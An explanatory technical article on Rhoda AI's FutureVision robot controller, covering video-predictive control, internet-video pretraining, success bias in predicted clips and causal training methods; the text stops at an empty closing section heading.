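# How Rhoda AI's FutureVision uses video-predictive control for robots

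## What FutureVision is and why robot data is scarce

FutureVision is a robot control system from Rhoda AI, a company in Palo Alto, California. Several times a second, one model generates a short video of what the robot's cameras should show next if the task goes well, and a second model works out the movements that would produce that result. Rhoda calls this video-predictive control. The company trains the video model mostly on hundreds of millions of ordinary internet videos, betting that they can substitute for much of the robot data that nobody has managed to collect.

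Rhoda unveiled the system on 10 March 2026 after 18 months out of public view, according to *Rhoda AI exits stealth mode with $450M Series A* (Robotics 24/7, 2026). It announced $450 million in funding the same day. *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) put the company's valuation at $1.7 billion.

Rhoda's co-founders include Jagdeep Singh, the chief executive, and Eric Chan, the chief scientist. Rhoda is Singh's seventh company, according to an interview with him by Mayfield, a venture firm that invested in it. Sources differ slightly on the other co-founders. The journalist John Koetsier introduces Andrew Wooten as a co-founder in *Rhoda AI*, a podcast interview. The company database Kscope lists Wooten only as chief product officer, and gives the co-founder title to Changan Chen, the chief research officer, and Gordon Wetzstein, a Stanford professor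 who advises the company.

FutureVision is Rhoda's product, and the Direct Video-Action model, or DVA, is the architecture underneath it. *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (The Robot Report, 2026) describes FutureVision as the company's "intelligence layer", a foundation model (one large model that serves many tasks) that runs Rhoda's own systems today and that Rhoda expects to license to other robot makers. The DVA pairs a video model with a second model that turns its predictions into robot actions. For now, Rhoda mostly uses other companies' robots. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda puts its model on off-the-shelf seven-joint industrial arms, already certified for factory use, while it develops its own wheeled humanoid.

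### Why there is no internet of robot actions

Most factory robots today don't learn. An engineer programs a path and the arm repeats it. This works very well, but only if the part arrives in the same place every time.

A robot that has to open boxes of different sizes, or pick crumpled packaging out of a bin, needs something more flexible than a stored path. It needs a policy, which is a rule or model that determines what the robot does based on what it has observed. A policy can be a few lines of code ("if the bin is empty, stop"), but in current research it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and outputs the next movement. Such a network has to learn from examples, which are scarce in robotics.

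The largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot*. People had already written the text for their own reasons, and it was in the right form because a language model's output is also text. The equivalent for a robot would be a record that pairs what its cameras saw with what its motors did, moment by moment. People had no reason to post such records online, so such data is scarce. A video of someone making coffee comes close, but it shows a human hand and leaves out the joint angles and grip force. Robots have therefore missed out on the gains that language and vision models get from large-scale pretraining, as Fu (2026) observes in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis that also notes that robot data is expensive.

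Robot training data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, often wearing gloves or other sensors that capture hand positions, while the system records the camera images and movements. The policy then learns to imitate the recordings. Each hour of data takes a robot and at least an hour of someone's time. Wooten told Koetsier that one group had announced a collection of 700,000 hours. If all of it were recorded by teleoperation, that would be 350 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

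Robot data is limited in variety as well as volume. People usually record demonstrations in a handful of rooms with the same tables, lamps and objects, and a policy trained only on those can fail when small details change. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by SiliconANGLE, Singh gave the example of a phone lying at a different angle from the one in the recordings, which alone might be enough to make the model fail. This is called distribution shift, where the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. Such shifts happen constantly in a factory. Many companies supplement their recordings with synthetic data, but according to SiliconANGLE, synthetic examples have trouble reproducing the failures and odd cases common in real footage.

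Rhoda's way around this came from another field with too little data. Wooten said Chan built generative models of three-dimensional spaces for his doctorate. Other researchers were building such spaces in simulation or scanning real ones with special cameras, but Chan thought neither method would produce enough variety. He found a way to train on ordinary two-dimensional images instead, of which there is a practically endless supply. Rhoda uses internet video the same way. It is, strictly speaking, the wrong kind of data, but there is a huge amount of it and it shows how real objects behave.

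### What a vision-language-action model learns from what

Rhoda presents its design as an alternative to the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which Wooten calls the big paradigm of 2025. Developers build a VLA in two stages. They start with a model already trained on huge quantities of images and text, which can name the objects in a picture and describe the steps of a task. Then they train it further on robot recordings until it can output movements. This approach is appealing because the first stage provides a great deal of general knowledge that nobody has to teach the robot by hand.

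Wooten objects that a VLA learns words and images in the first stage but learns movement only in the second, from the scarce robot data. In his example, a VLA may identify a bottle correctly and still fumble when the arm reaches for it, because nothing in the image-and-text stage covered reaching. Developers then collect more and more robot hours to fill the gap. By his account, a fairly simple task takes on the order of 10,000 hours, compared with as few as ten for Rhoda.

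Yilun Du, a Harvard researcher outside the company, makes a similar point in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*: "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves." Du isn't neutral either, as his team also trained a robot system on video, but his observation is hard to dispute. For example, a recipe may include the instruction to fold in the egg whites without describing the path of the spoon.

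But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than Wooten draws from it. Internet video contains no robot actions either, so Rhoda's model also has to learn from robot recordings how a particular arm moves and which commands produce the motion in a predicted clip. Rhoda's claim is therefore that a model that already predicts how a cup tips or a cardboard flap bends has less left to learn from robot data than one that can only name the cup and the flap. That is plausible, but how much less has to be measured and will depend on the task. Wooten also seems to overstate the case in saying that a VLA gets no physical reasoning from its first stage. Photographs show no motion, but they hold some information about how objects rest on one another and where people grip them.

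VLA developers respond differently to the same shortage. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, which builds VLAs, agree that hardware isn't what holds robots back. They propose training larger models on more varied data, as happened with language and vision. They want one general-purpose model for many tasks and many robot bodies, which would let recordings from one machine help train another. They also want robots to go beyond imitation through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score for the result and adjusts. A robot that practises by itself doesn't need a person steering it for every hour it records, which can lower the cost of data.

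Newer VLAs have also begun to include first-person video of people in their training data, so Wooten's description of a model that learns language from the internet and movement only from robots fits them less well than it fit earlier VLAs.

The two camps share many goals. Singh told Mayfield that he expects a "data flywheel", in which robots at work in factories record new data, the data improves the model, and the better model takes on more tasks. Physical Intelligence's researchers could say the same about their own robots. The camps disagree about what a model should learn before it trains on robot data, and whether that earlier learning still matters once somebody has collected a very large number of hours of robot data.

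### One pass through the loop

Suppose the task is to pick up a cup. The robot's cameras show a table, the cup, and the robot's arm some way to the left. The video model receives these images and the frames just before them.

The model then generates a short video of the arm moving toward the cup. Wooten says each prediction reaches about half a second ahead, so the clip shows only the next part of the reach. The cup, table and arm look like the real ones because the clip continues from the camera images.

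The network generates the clip through a process called denoising. In training, engineers add random noise to a real video, like the static on an untuned television, and train the network to estimate what the noise covered. They repeat this with a vast number of videos and different amounts of noise. The trained network can then start from pure static and remove a little at a time until a clean video is left. On its own, this would produce an arbitrary plausible video, so the network also takes the recent camera frames as input at every step to make the clip match this table and this cup. Denoising also works for data other than images, and robot researchers often use it to generate movements.

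The arm's motors need commands and can't use video directly, so the DVA's second model then works out the movements that would produce the predicted clip, including how far each joint should turn and when the gripper should start to close. The arm carries out those movements.

The cameras then take new images. If the gripper has brushed the cup and pushed it two centimetres to the right, these images show the cup's new position, and the next predicted clip shows the arm moving there. According to Robotics 24/7, the cycle repeats every few hundred milliseconds, so a two-second reach would involve perhaps half a dozen predictions. Engineers call this closed-loop control. An open-loop system would plan the entire reach at the start and carry it out without checking, so its gripper would close where the cup used to be. VLAs also typically take in fresh images between short runs of movement, so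 this contrast, which Rhoda emphasises in its launch material, doesn't distinguish the DVA from them. Rhoda's loop is unusual because it predicts video as a step between taking in images and moving the robot.

That video also makes the loop hard to build. Most video models take around 30 seconds to generate a clip, Wooten said, and the cup may have moved by then. A clip can also look convincing but get the physics slightly wrong. A viewer may not notice that a hand passes a centimetre too high, but a robot that copies the motion will miss the cup. Rhoda spent its first year and a half developing a model fast and accurate enough to control a robot.

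A person may also want to tell the robot which object to pick up. Wooten said Rhoda would probably use a language model to handle the conversation and break the request into short instructions, such as moving left and picking up a tennis ball. The video model would take each instruction as an additional input and generate a clip of the robot carrying it out.

### What Rhoda has published

Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (March 2026), a technical post, is the company's main account of how FutureVision works. Other sources include the launch press release, which the trade press followed closely, and several interviews. Koetsier's interview with Wooten is the most informative for a general audience. Chan, Chen and their colleague Tongzhou Mu explained the approach on a research podcast, RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy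 Learners*. The company appears to have published no further technical material by early December 2026.

Nearly all of this comes from people with a stake in Rhoda. Mayfield invested in the company before interviewing its chief executive. The press release includes praise from Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen executive whose venture firm, Leitmotif, is also an investor. The descriptions may still be accurate, and the engineers who built a system are often the only people who can explain it. But Rhoda has released no research paper, no model that others could run and no score on a public benchmark. It also hasn't said how large its models are or how often its robots succeed. The closest thing to a result in the launch material is a factory evaluation. Rhoda said its system completed each cycle of a component-processing job in under two minutes, without human help, and beat the customer's targets,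 but it didn't give the number of cycles, the number of failures or the targets.

Some companies with similar technology disclose much more. In November 2026 Runway, a company known for AI video generation, released *Praxis-1*, a robot model that also starts from video pretraining. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark from NVIDIA. In a field test at a partner company, it learned to handle wooden planks from thirty minutes of examples and then cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. Those figures also come from Runway, but other laboratories can rerun the benchmark to check its result.

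## How predicting video becomes choosing an action

The video model in FutureVision's DVA generates a clip that already shows the robot doing the task, so most of the decision has been made before the second model works out any movements. The video model receives no proposed movement and compares no alternatives. A system that tried out moves like a chess program would instead predict the results of moving the arm left and of moving it right, then choose the better one.

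### Sample a future, then infer the actions

In the language of probability, one pass through the loop consists of two draws:

1. Sample a future from p(future | history, instruction).
2. Sample actions from p(actions | history, future).

The vertical bar means "given". The history is what the cameras have shown recently, and the future is the next stretch of video.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) write out the same two factors for a whole family of robot models in *Is the Future Compatible?*. The split follows from the basic rule that the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The only simplification is that step two leaves out the instruction, which is reasonable as long as the clip makes the task clear. Once the video shows the gripper closing on the red cup, the words "pick up the red cup" add little about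 how the joints should turn.

Together, the two steps amount to imitation. If both models fitted the robot recordings perfectly, the robot would act as the human operators did in the same situations, with the same mix of good and bad choices. Training a VLA on those recordings is meant to achieve the same result without predicting video. Predicting video first lets developers use internet video, since step one involves no actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes both this advantage and the drawback that errors in the predicted images carry over into the actions. Step two may also be easier to learn, since *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that inferring an action from the scene before and after it is often simpler than learning what an expert would do.

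Some world-action models, or WAMs, generate video and actions together instead, so each can influence the other. *Long-WAM* (2026) predicts video first and then produces actions, an order it enforces inside the network. The part that predicts video has no access to the actions, while the part that produces actions uses both the history and the predicted future.

### A box near the edge of a table

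In its launch press release, Rhoda AI calls the approach "closed-loop video predictive control". The name resembles that of model predictive control, an older engineering method, and both methods repeatedly predict a little way ahead, act and look again. But model predictive control searches over possible actions for the one with the lowest cost, a number that a formula assigns to each predicted outcome.

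Suppose a box sits 10 cm from the right-hand edge of a table, and the robot should move it to a mark 30 cm to the left. A model predictive controller needs this goal as a formula. In one version from Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, the user clicks on the box in the camera image and then on the place where it should go. The cost of a plan is the expected distance between the box and that place, added up over all the predicted frames. The controller proposes several movements, and a video model predicts what the box would do under each. With three candidates and three predicted frames, the numbers might look like this:

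| Candidate movement | Predicted distance from the mark (cm) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box from its left side | 34, 38, 45 | 117 |
| Press down on the top | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |
| Reach around and push from its right side | 30, 22, 14 | 66 |

The third candidate scores best, so the robot carries out the first movement in that plan, takes a new image and starts again. The full algorithm also refines its candidates by drawing a batch of random action sequences, keeping the few that score best, drawing a new batch that resembles them and repeating. The procedure has no separate penalty for falling off the table. The first candidate is rejected because it takes the box further from the mark. If the user had clicked on a spot beyond the right-hand edge, pushing the box off would score better.

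The DVA would start from the same camera images and an instruction to move the box to the mark. Engineers have post-trained its video model on recordings of operators reaching around similar boxes and pushing them to the mark, so the model generates a clip in which the gripper travels toward the box's right side, and the arm follows. The system never measures a distance to the mark, and it doesn't generate and reject a clip of the box falling. If the operators had pushed every box over the edge into a bin, the clip would show the robot doing that. The goal comes from the examples, and the instruction selects among the tasks they cover.

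Each source of goals has its problems. A cost function can be hard to write well. Ebert and colleagues found that when the cost function compares each predicted image, pixel by pixel, with a photograph of the finished task, the planner tends to match the arm's position and neglect smaller objects, because the arm takes up so much of the picture. Demonstrations avoid this problem because nobody has to write the goal as a formula. But a planner with a good video model can discover a movement that nobody demonstrated, and a user can give it a new goal with two clicks. However, the planner needs a separate prediction for every candidate, whereas the DVA can work with one clip per cycle.

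### From searching over actions to generating a plan

Robots first used video prediction to search over possible actions. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten arms make 50,000 random pushes in bins of objects, and trained a network to predict the next camera images from the current ones and a series of commands. A user then marked a point on an object and a destination, and the planner searched for the commands most likely to move that point to the destination. Ebert and colleagues extended this to grasping and to folding cloth. Their robot pushed objects to within about 7.5 cm of the destination in 83% of short pushes but only 20% of long ones. Adding a network that tracked the object from image to image raised the figure for long pushes to 66%.

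The robots in these projects collected their own data without a person steering them. But the video model took commands as input, so every training clip had to come with the commands that produced it. This ruled out internet video.

Du (the Harvard researcher quoted earlier), Yang and colleagues took the commands out of the video model in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). Their system, UniPi, generates a video plan from one camera image and a written instruction. A small inverse dynamics model then infers the actions that link each frame to the next. The DVA follows the same two steps. UniPi needs no cost function. In a simulated block-arranging task, it completed 60% of placing instructions with combinations it had not been trained on, compared with 13% for the best of four other methods.

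To save computation, however, UniPi ran open loop in those experiments, carrying out its first plan to the end. Du and colleagues noted that the system could generate new actions after each step, and called this "model predictive control" even though it involves no search and no cost function. Some researchers thus use the term for any controller that keeps replanning, which adds to the confusion around Rhoda's phrase.

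A partial fix followed within the year. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a reimplementation of UniPi that carried out the actions from one clip, generated a new clip from where the robot ended up, and repeated the process. Good video of real scenes was still hard to generate.

Closing the loop gives small errors less time to build up. Rhoda's clip only has to be right until the next one replaces it, while UniPi's plan had to be right about the whole task from the first image. But the model now has to continue from situations that its own mistakes created, such as a box turned sideways by a clumsy push, and the demonstrations may contain few of those.

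### When the clip shows a lucky result

The design's weak point is that a single prediction covers both the robot and the rest of the world. In the box example, the clip shows the gripper's motion, which the motors control, and the box's motion, which also depends on the box's weight and its friction with the table. The clip doesn't distinguish between the two, so the model can generate a good outcome that the robot's movements don't reliably cause.

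To see how, suppose the operators record 100 slow pushes and 100 quick shoves. Every slow push leaves the box on the mark. After a shove, the box slides freely, and half the time it goes off the far side of the table instead of stopping on the mark. The team then deletes the recordings in which the box fell, which leaves 100 slow pushes and 50 shoves, all successful. A video model that fits these recordings perfectly will generate a shove a third of the time, and the shoves in its clips will always work. When the real robot follows those clips, half of its shoves will still send the box off the table, so it will drop one box in six.

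Deleting the failures still helped, because a robot that imitated all the recordings would drop one box in four. But adding more recordings filtered the same way wouldn't reduce drops below one in six. A planner that accurately predicted the range of outcomes for each movement would choose the slow push every time.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analysed this problem in policies that take a desired score as an input. In their example, a safe action always scores 1, while a gamble sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. If the data contains both equally often, a policy given a target score of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has. They proved that such a policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if, once the past and the actions are known, the outcome gives no extra information about what the environment will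 do. "The robot shoves the box" meets this condition, but "the box stops on the mark" does not, because it reveals how the slide turned out.

The gap can be much larger when the best reward is rare. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy that aims for the best result in its data takes the 1% chance and earns 1 on average.

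Both groups propose removing luck from the description of the future that the policy receives. Paster and colleagues group recordings by the agent's behaviour and label each group with its average score. On a version of the puzzle game 2048, this raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the highest achievable. Yang and colleagues train a compressed description of the future that is constrained to carry no information about chance events. This seems harder to do with video, because a video of the future shows chance events along with everything else.

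Neither group studied video models, and the DVA differs from their policies in that it samples a typical future rather than an unusually good one. If the recordings include failures at their true rate, the clips should too, and the robot's choices will match the operators' with no extra preference for gambles. Anything that favours good endings introduces the bias, such as deleting failed recordings or choosing the most promising of several clips. The setting also matters, because a factory line with conveyors and sliding parts leaves more to chance than a static scene does. Du told the Kempner Institute that many of his team's more recent tasks take place in fairly static environments, where little moves unless the robot moves it.

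### Evidence from robot models, and some remedies

Video models seem biased toward predicting success. In one test case from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot video prediction, the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift. *MiraBench* calls this optimism bias and attributes it to training data that mostly shows successes.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the bias toward predicting success in models that predict the result of a given series of actions. They altered the movements in successful recordings, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and then ran the altered versions to see which failed. On 484 failures in a simulated benchmark, a model trained only on the standard data rated about 80% as likely successes. After training on the altered runs, four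 versions of the model rated 30% to 43% as likely successes. On a physical arm, the share of failures for which the model predicted a success-like result fell from 90% to 33%.

The kind of failure in the training data mattered a great deal. With the same amount of data, the altered runs produced a gap of 0.124 between the scores for successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for ordinary failures collected by running a policy. An altered run starts from the same scene as a success and differs only in the movement, so it shows what the movement changed. Ordinary demonstrations rarely provide this comparison. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a skilled operator picks actions that already suit the scene, so a model can learn the usual outcome while ignoring the command. The repair also raised the share of successes that the model mistook for failures, from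 31% to 38% in the main simulated test.

These results apply only partly to the DVA. Its video model receives no command, so the problem of ignored commands doesn't arise. But if its post-training recordings mostly show successes, the clips it generates will probably be biased toward success too.

It is less clear how much a lucky ending in the clip would change the robot's movements. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the predicted future while simulated robots were working. Heavy noise changed the actions by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the two predicted moments did much more harm, cutting success by 24 to 32 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests the actions depend more on the broad direction of events than on details such as where the box stops. But noise differs from a clear picture of the wrong outcome,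 and the tested models, unlike the DVA, generated video and actions together.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the most direct remedy in *CAG-WAM*. Their system predicts two futures from the same scene, one with a candidate action and one without it, and subtracts the second future's score from the first's. If a box is already sliding toward the mark, almost any action will appear to lead to a good result, and the subtraction shows whether the action contributed anything. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking, but it can show that even the best candidate is worse than leaving the box alone. The system uses this difference in training and to decide when to revise an action before the robot moves. To use this method, Rhoda would need a video model that takes actions as input, the component that UniPi removed to learn from unlabelled video.

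The similarly named *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different confusion, in which a policy fits its demonstrations perfectly while relying on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the tablecloth. It adds a component to NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model that steers the action part toward a small number of image regions. Average success across 17 simulated tasks nearly doubled compared with the same model without the component, and a real arm went from stacking cubes in fewer than half of its trials to succeeding in most. On the four tasks where the system did best, it succeeded 71% of the time with the full image, 60% when it could see only the selected regions, and 25% when it could see only the same number of regions chosen at random. This is good evidence that the component finds the objects that matter. It doesn't address predicted luck, because it selects only from images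 the cameras have already taken and doesn't change the predicted future, so a robot that ignores the tablecloth can still shove the box and drop it.

A simpler safeguard is to compare each clip with what the cameras record afterwards. Ruan and colleagues tested this on LingBot-VA, which, like the DVA, predicts images first and then infers actions. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Predicted images matched the real ones more closely in a successful attempt than in a failed one about 88% of the time, excluding tasks where failed attempts tended to have the closer match. In those tasks, the robot had often stalled, and the model correctly predicted that nothing would happen.

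Because the DVA keeps predicting from new images, it can often recover after predicting a lucky outcome that doesn't happen. For example, if the box stops short of the mark, the next clip can show another push. But the new images arrive too late to help if the box has already gone over the edge.

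## Training the video model on internet video

At launch, Rhoda announced that its internet video collection held hundreds of millions of videos, while the notes to the RoboPapers episode describe it as hundreds of years of footage. The two figures are consistent if most of the videos are short. For example, 100 million videos totalling 100 years of footage would average about 32 seconds each. TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with 450m Series A* (2026), which summarises an interview with Singh, calls the videos "clips".

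The average of half a minute is only a rough figure, because "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900 in either number. The average could be anywhere from 7 seconds to more than two minutes.

If "hundreds of years" means about 300, Rhoda's collection comes to 2.6 million hours. Robot datasets have started to approach that size. Wooten mentioned a 700,000-hour collection to Koetsier, without naming its owner. That is more than a quarter of Rhoda's total, and even 900 years of footage would be only about eleven times as much. Most groups have far less robot footage, though. *Long-WAM*'s video model trained on about 10,000 hours of robot video and first-person video of people. Meta has also used web video on a scale similar to Rhoda's. Its video model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of it, according to Peike Li in *Robotics has a scaling law*.

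These totals also depend on how the footage is counted. The 10,000 hours come from multiplying 2.25 million training samples by 16 seconds each, but *Long-WAM* notes that some samples overlap, so there are less than 10,000 hours of distinct footage. Rhoda hasn't explained how it counted.

The variety of internet video is a better reason to train on it than the volume. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024) found that the largest open robot dataset of the time fell far short of internet video in both variety and volume. Robot companies have since narrowed the gap in hours, but even a very long robot dataset shows only robots doing tasks that someone chose to record. Rhoda's clips include waves on a beach, according to TBPN Digest. The theory is that the model picks up general physics from such varied video, much as a language model benefits from training on more than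 Shakespeare.

### What footage shows and what it leaves out

To predict the next half second of a video, a network has to learn how things tend to move. A dropped spoon speeds up as it falls, a towel sags between two hands, and a mug that passes behind a kettle comes out on the other side. Footage from moving cameras shows objects from several sides, so the network can learn their usual shapes. Videos of people also show typical behaviour, such as that a hand reaching for a door handle usually turns it. Learning such patterns helps a model whose clips have to show a robot finishing a task.

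But video leaves out much of the information a robot needs. A full milk carton looks the same as an empty one until somebody lifts it. Footage doesn't record grip force or the feel of an object starting to slip. It does hold some clues, such as a sponge denting under a light grip where a mug wouldn't, but the dent doesn't show how many newtons a gripper should apply.

Internet video also lacks robot actions. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary video training therefore doesn't teach a model how actions change the world. A video shows only one continuation of each scene, usually the one the person intended, and not what would have happened if they had pushed harder or let go early.

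*OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model that predicts the results of given actions improves when its training data includes different movements from the same starting state. The researchers used a simulator, where they could return to that state and try a different movement each time. They then checked whether the model's predicted video matched the correct one of 16 outcomes that all began from the same state. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time. The model was right 21.1% of the time without the alternative movements in its training data and 71.3% of the time with them. Rhoda's video model takes no actions as input, so the test doesn't apply to it directly, but the result suggests that more footage of people succeeding at things won't by itself teach the consequences of unusual movements.

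The accuracy of the physics in generated video remains uncertain. Wooten said that OpenAI's Sora, when asked for a horse walking up a hill, produces a plausible clip with imperfect physics. He said Rhoda's model has real-world accuracy, but the company has published no measurement of it. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* reports a related test of the Du team's model, which generates videos of whole tasks for robots to follow. The model produced a clip showing the completed task 59.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the next-best model.

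Even the better model failed on about four tasks in ten. The test is only a rough measure of physics, because a clip can fail because it doesn't follow the instruction, or pass by showing a finished task that no real gripper could have completed. Clips of whole tasks are also harder to generate correctly than Rhoda's half-second clips, although Rhoda's need to be more precise.

### Denoising the next chunk

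The pretraining task is to continue a video. Engineers cut the video into chunks of a few frames each, and the model learns which chunks are likely to follow the ones before. Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, a paper on video generation, use the standard formula, which turns the probability of a whole video into a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first chunk and xₙ is the last. The formula is exact, and language models use it too, with word fragments in place of chunks. The paper comes from Stanford, but three of its four authors, Chan, Chen and Wetzstein, also have roles at Rhoda.

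A language model can give a probability for every possible next fragment. Nobody can list every possible next image, so video models usually learn each factor by denoising. In the version that *Long-WAM* uses, leaving aside some refinements, a training step for one chunk goes like this:

1. Pick a noise level σ between 0 and 1.
2. Blend the real chunk x with random noise ε to get (1 − σ)x + σε.
3. Have the network estimate ε − x from the blend, the noise level and the earlier chunks.
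4. Take the squared error of the estimate as the loss, and adjust the network to reduce it.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.8, its random noise is −0.4 and σ is 0.25. The blend is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The correct estimate is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, and subtracting a quarter of that from 0.5 gives back the original 0.8. If the network's estimate were −1.0, the loss would be 0.04 and the recovered brightness would be 0.75. Most models work on compressed images to save computation. Po and colleagues compress 81 frames into 21 before training.

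Denoising helps when more than one future is possible. If a cup might tip left or right, a network that predicts the next image in one step would minimize squared error by producing a blurry average of the two outcomes. A network that starts from static and removes it gradually can form a rough image of one outcome early and then sharpen it.

### Causal and bidirectional models

The best-known video generators are bidirectional, meaning they denoise all the frames of a clip together, and each frame can draw on every other, including later ones. If the clip has to end with a full glass, for example, the network can make the earlier frames show somebody pouring. This suits making a short film but not controlling a robot, which has to act before the later frames exist.

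A causal video model predicts each chunk from earlier chunks only. These models are transformers, which process each part of the input using information from the other parts. Engineers make a transformer causal by adding a mask that prevents each chunk from using information from later chunks. Frames within the same chunk can usually still use information from one another. A causal model can keep extending a video, whereas a bidirectional model generates clips of a fixed length.

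Many groups convert an existing bidirectional model. Wan, an open video generator from Alibaba, is a popular starting point. Po and colleagues converted a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Yu and colleagues converted one with 5 billion. Converting a model avoids having to teach a new one what the world looks like. But the converted model has to learn to predict without the end of the clip, which it could always use before. Zhang and colleagues argue that the conversion relies on scarce robot data and may erase some of what the model learned from the web, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

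Rhoda avoids the conversion by training a causal model from the start. The Robot Report calls this "natively autoregressive" pretraining. An autoregressive model predicts each part of a sequence from the parts before it.

Conversion can work well, though. After Yu and colleagues trained their converted model on more than 10,000 hours of robot and human-interaction video, its success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, rose from 68.4% to 97.8%. This step needed no action-labeled data, the scarcest kind. Rhoda's Chen co-wrote the paper. The model received causal training and robot footage together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

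*Long-WAM* makes a closer comparison, giving the same causal robot training to models with different video pretraining. When the models received only the current camera image, the one with causal pretraining on robot video beat the one with bidirectional pretraining by 3.3 percentage points, and its lead grew with longer histories. But the causal model was also trained on robot footage that the other wasn't, and its training started from an existing video generator. Neither study tests whether training from scratch, as Rhoda did, is worthwhile.

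### Clean history without the waste

While a robot works, its cameras keep supplying real images, so each new prediction can start from a clean history. It makes sense to train the model the same way, by giving it clean chunks of video and having it denoise the next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model always receives the correct earlier chunks, as if from a teacher, rather than its own predictions, which may contain mistakes.

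The simplest way to train the model wastes computation. If a 200-frame clip is cut into 25 chunks of 8 frames, the network processes the first 24 chunks as history and then denoises the last one. It processes the whole clip but learns from only one prediction, and the longer the history, the more computation each prediction takes.

Diffusion Forcing, a method from 2024, trains the network to predict every chunk of a video. Po and colleagues explain that it adds noise to every part of the video, with a separate random noise level for each part, and the network learns to denoise them all. Each chunk is therefore both a target and part of the history for later chunks. The drawback is that the history is noisy. If the noise levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average level in the history is 0.5, an equal mix of image and noise.

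A completely clean history almost never occurs. Suppose a frame counts as clean when its noise level is below 0.05, which happens one time in 20. If every frame has its own noise level, the chance that 100 frames of history are all clean is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. Giving each chunk a single noise level makes a clean history more likely, but still too rare. In Po and colleagues' setup, a clip has seven chunks, so the last one has six chunks of history. With evenly spread noise levels, all six would be clean once in 64 million clips, while their initial training run used about 1.5 million clips (16,000 batches of 96).

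These odds overstate the problem. The second chunk in a clip has only one chunk of history, which is clean 5% of the time. The network also receives the noise levels, so it can learn to rely more on clearer chunks, and it may handle a clean history well without having trained on one. Engineers could also choose low noise levels more often. Fine detail remains a concern, because heavy noise hides a gap of a few millimetres between a fingertip and a switch, and a network that trains mostly on noisy histories has few chances to learn to use such details.

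Rhoda's solution, which it calls Context Amortization, keeps the history clean and still makes a prediction at every position. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and this method spreads the cost of processing the history over many predictions. *Long-WAM* describes how a model can do this in one pass:

1. Make two copies of the clip, one clean and one noisy, with a separate noise level for each noisy chunk.
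2. Feed both copies to the network together.
3. Apply a mask so that each noisy chunk can draw only on itself and on the clean chunks before it. Noisy chunk 10 can use clean chunks 1 to 9. It can't use clean chunk 10, which contains the answer, or anything later.
4. Score the estimates for all the noisy chunks and average the losses.

The first chunk has no history, so the 25-chunk clip provides 24 training targets. To make those predictions separately, the network would process 2 chunks, then 3, and so on up to 25, for a total of 324. The combined pass processes only 48 chunks, with 24 clean ones as history and 24 noisy ones as targets.

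| Training method | History | Predictions with a history, per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last chunk only | Clean | 1 |
| Diffusion Forcing | Noisy | 24 |
| Context Amortization | Clean | 24 |

A model learns less from 24 predictions on one clip than from 24 predictions on different clips, because the predictions from one clip all show the same scene. They are also short-range, and Zhang and colleagues point out that neighbouring chunks often look so alike that a model can lower its loss by copying the previous chunk, without learning much about how things move. On a clip of a hand resting on a table, for example, copying would lower the loss at all 24 positions.

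Training on clean histories also doesn't teach the model to recover from its own errors, which build up when it generates long videos from its own output. This matters less on a robot that keeps taking new camera images. That difference may explain why Chan and Chen used Diffusion Forcing in their academic work on 30-second videos, while Rhoda trains its robot model on clean histories.

### How new the method is

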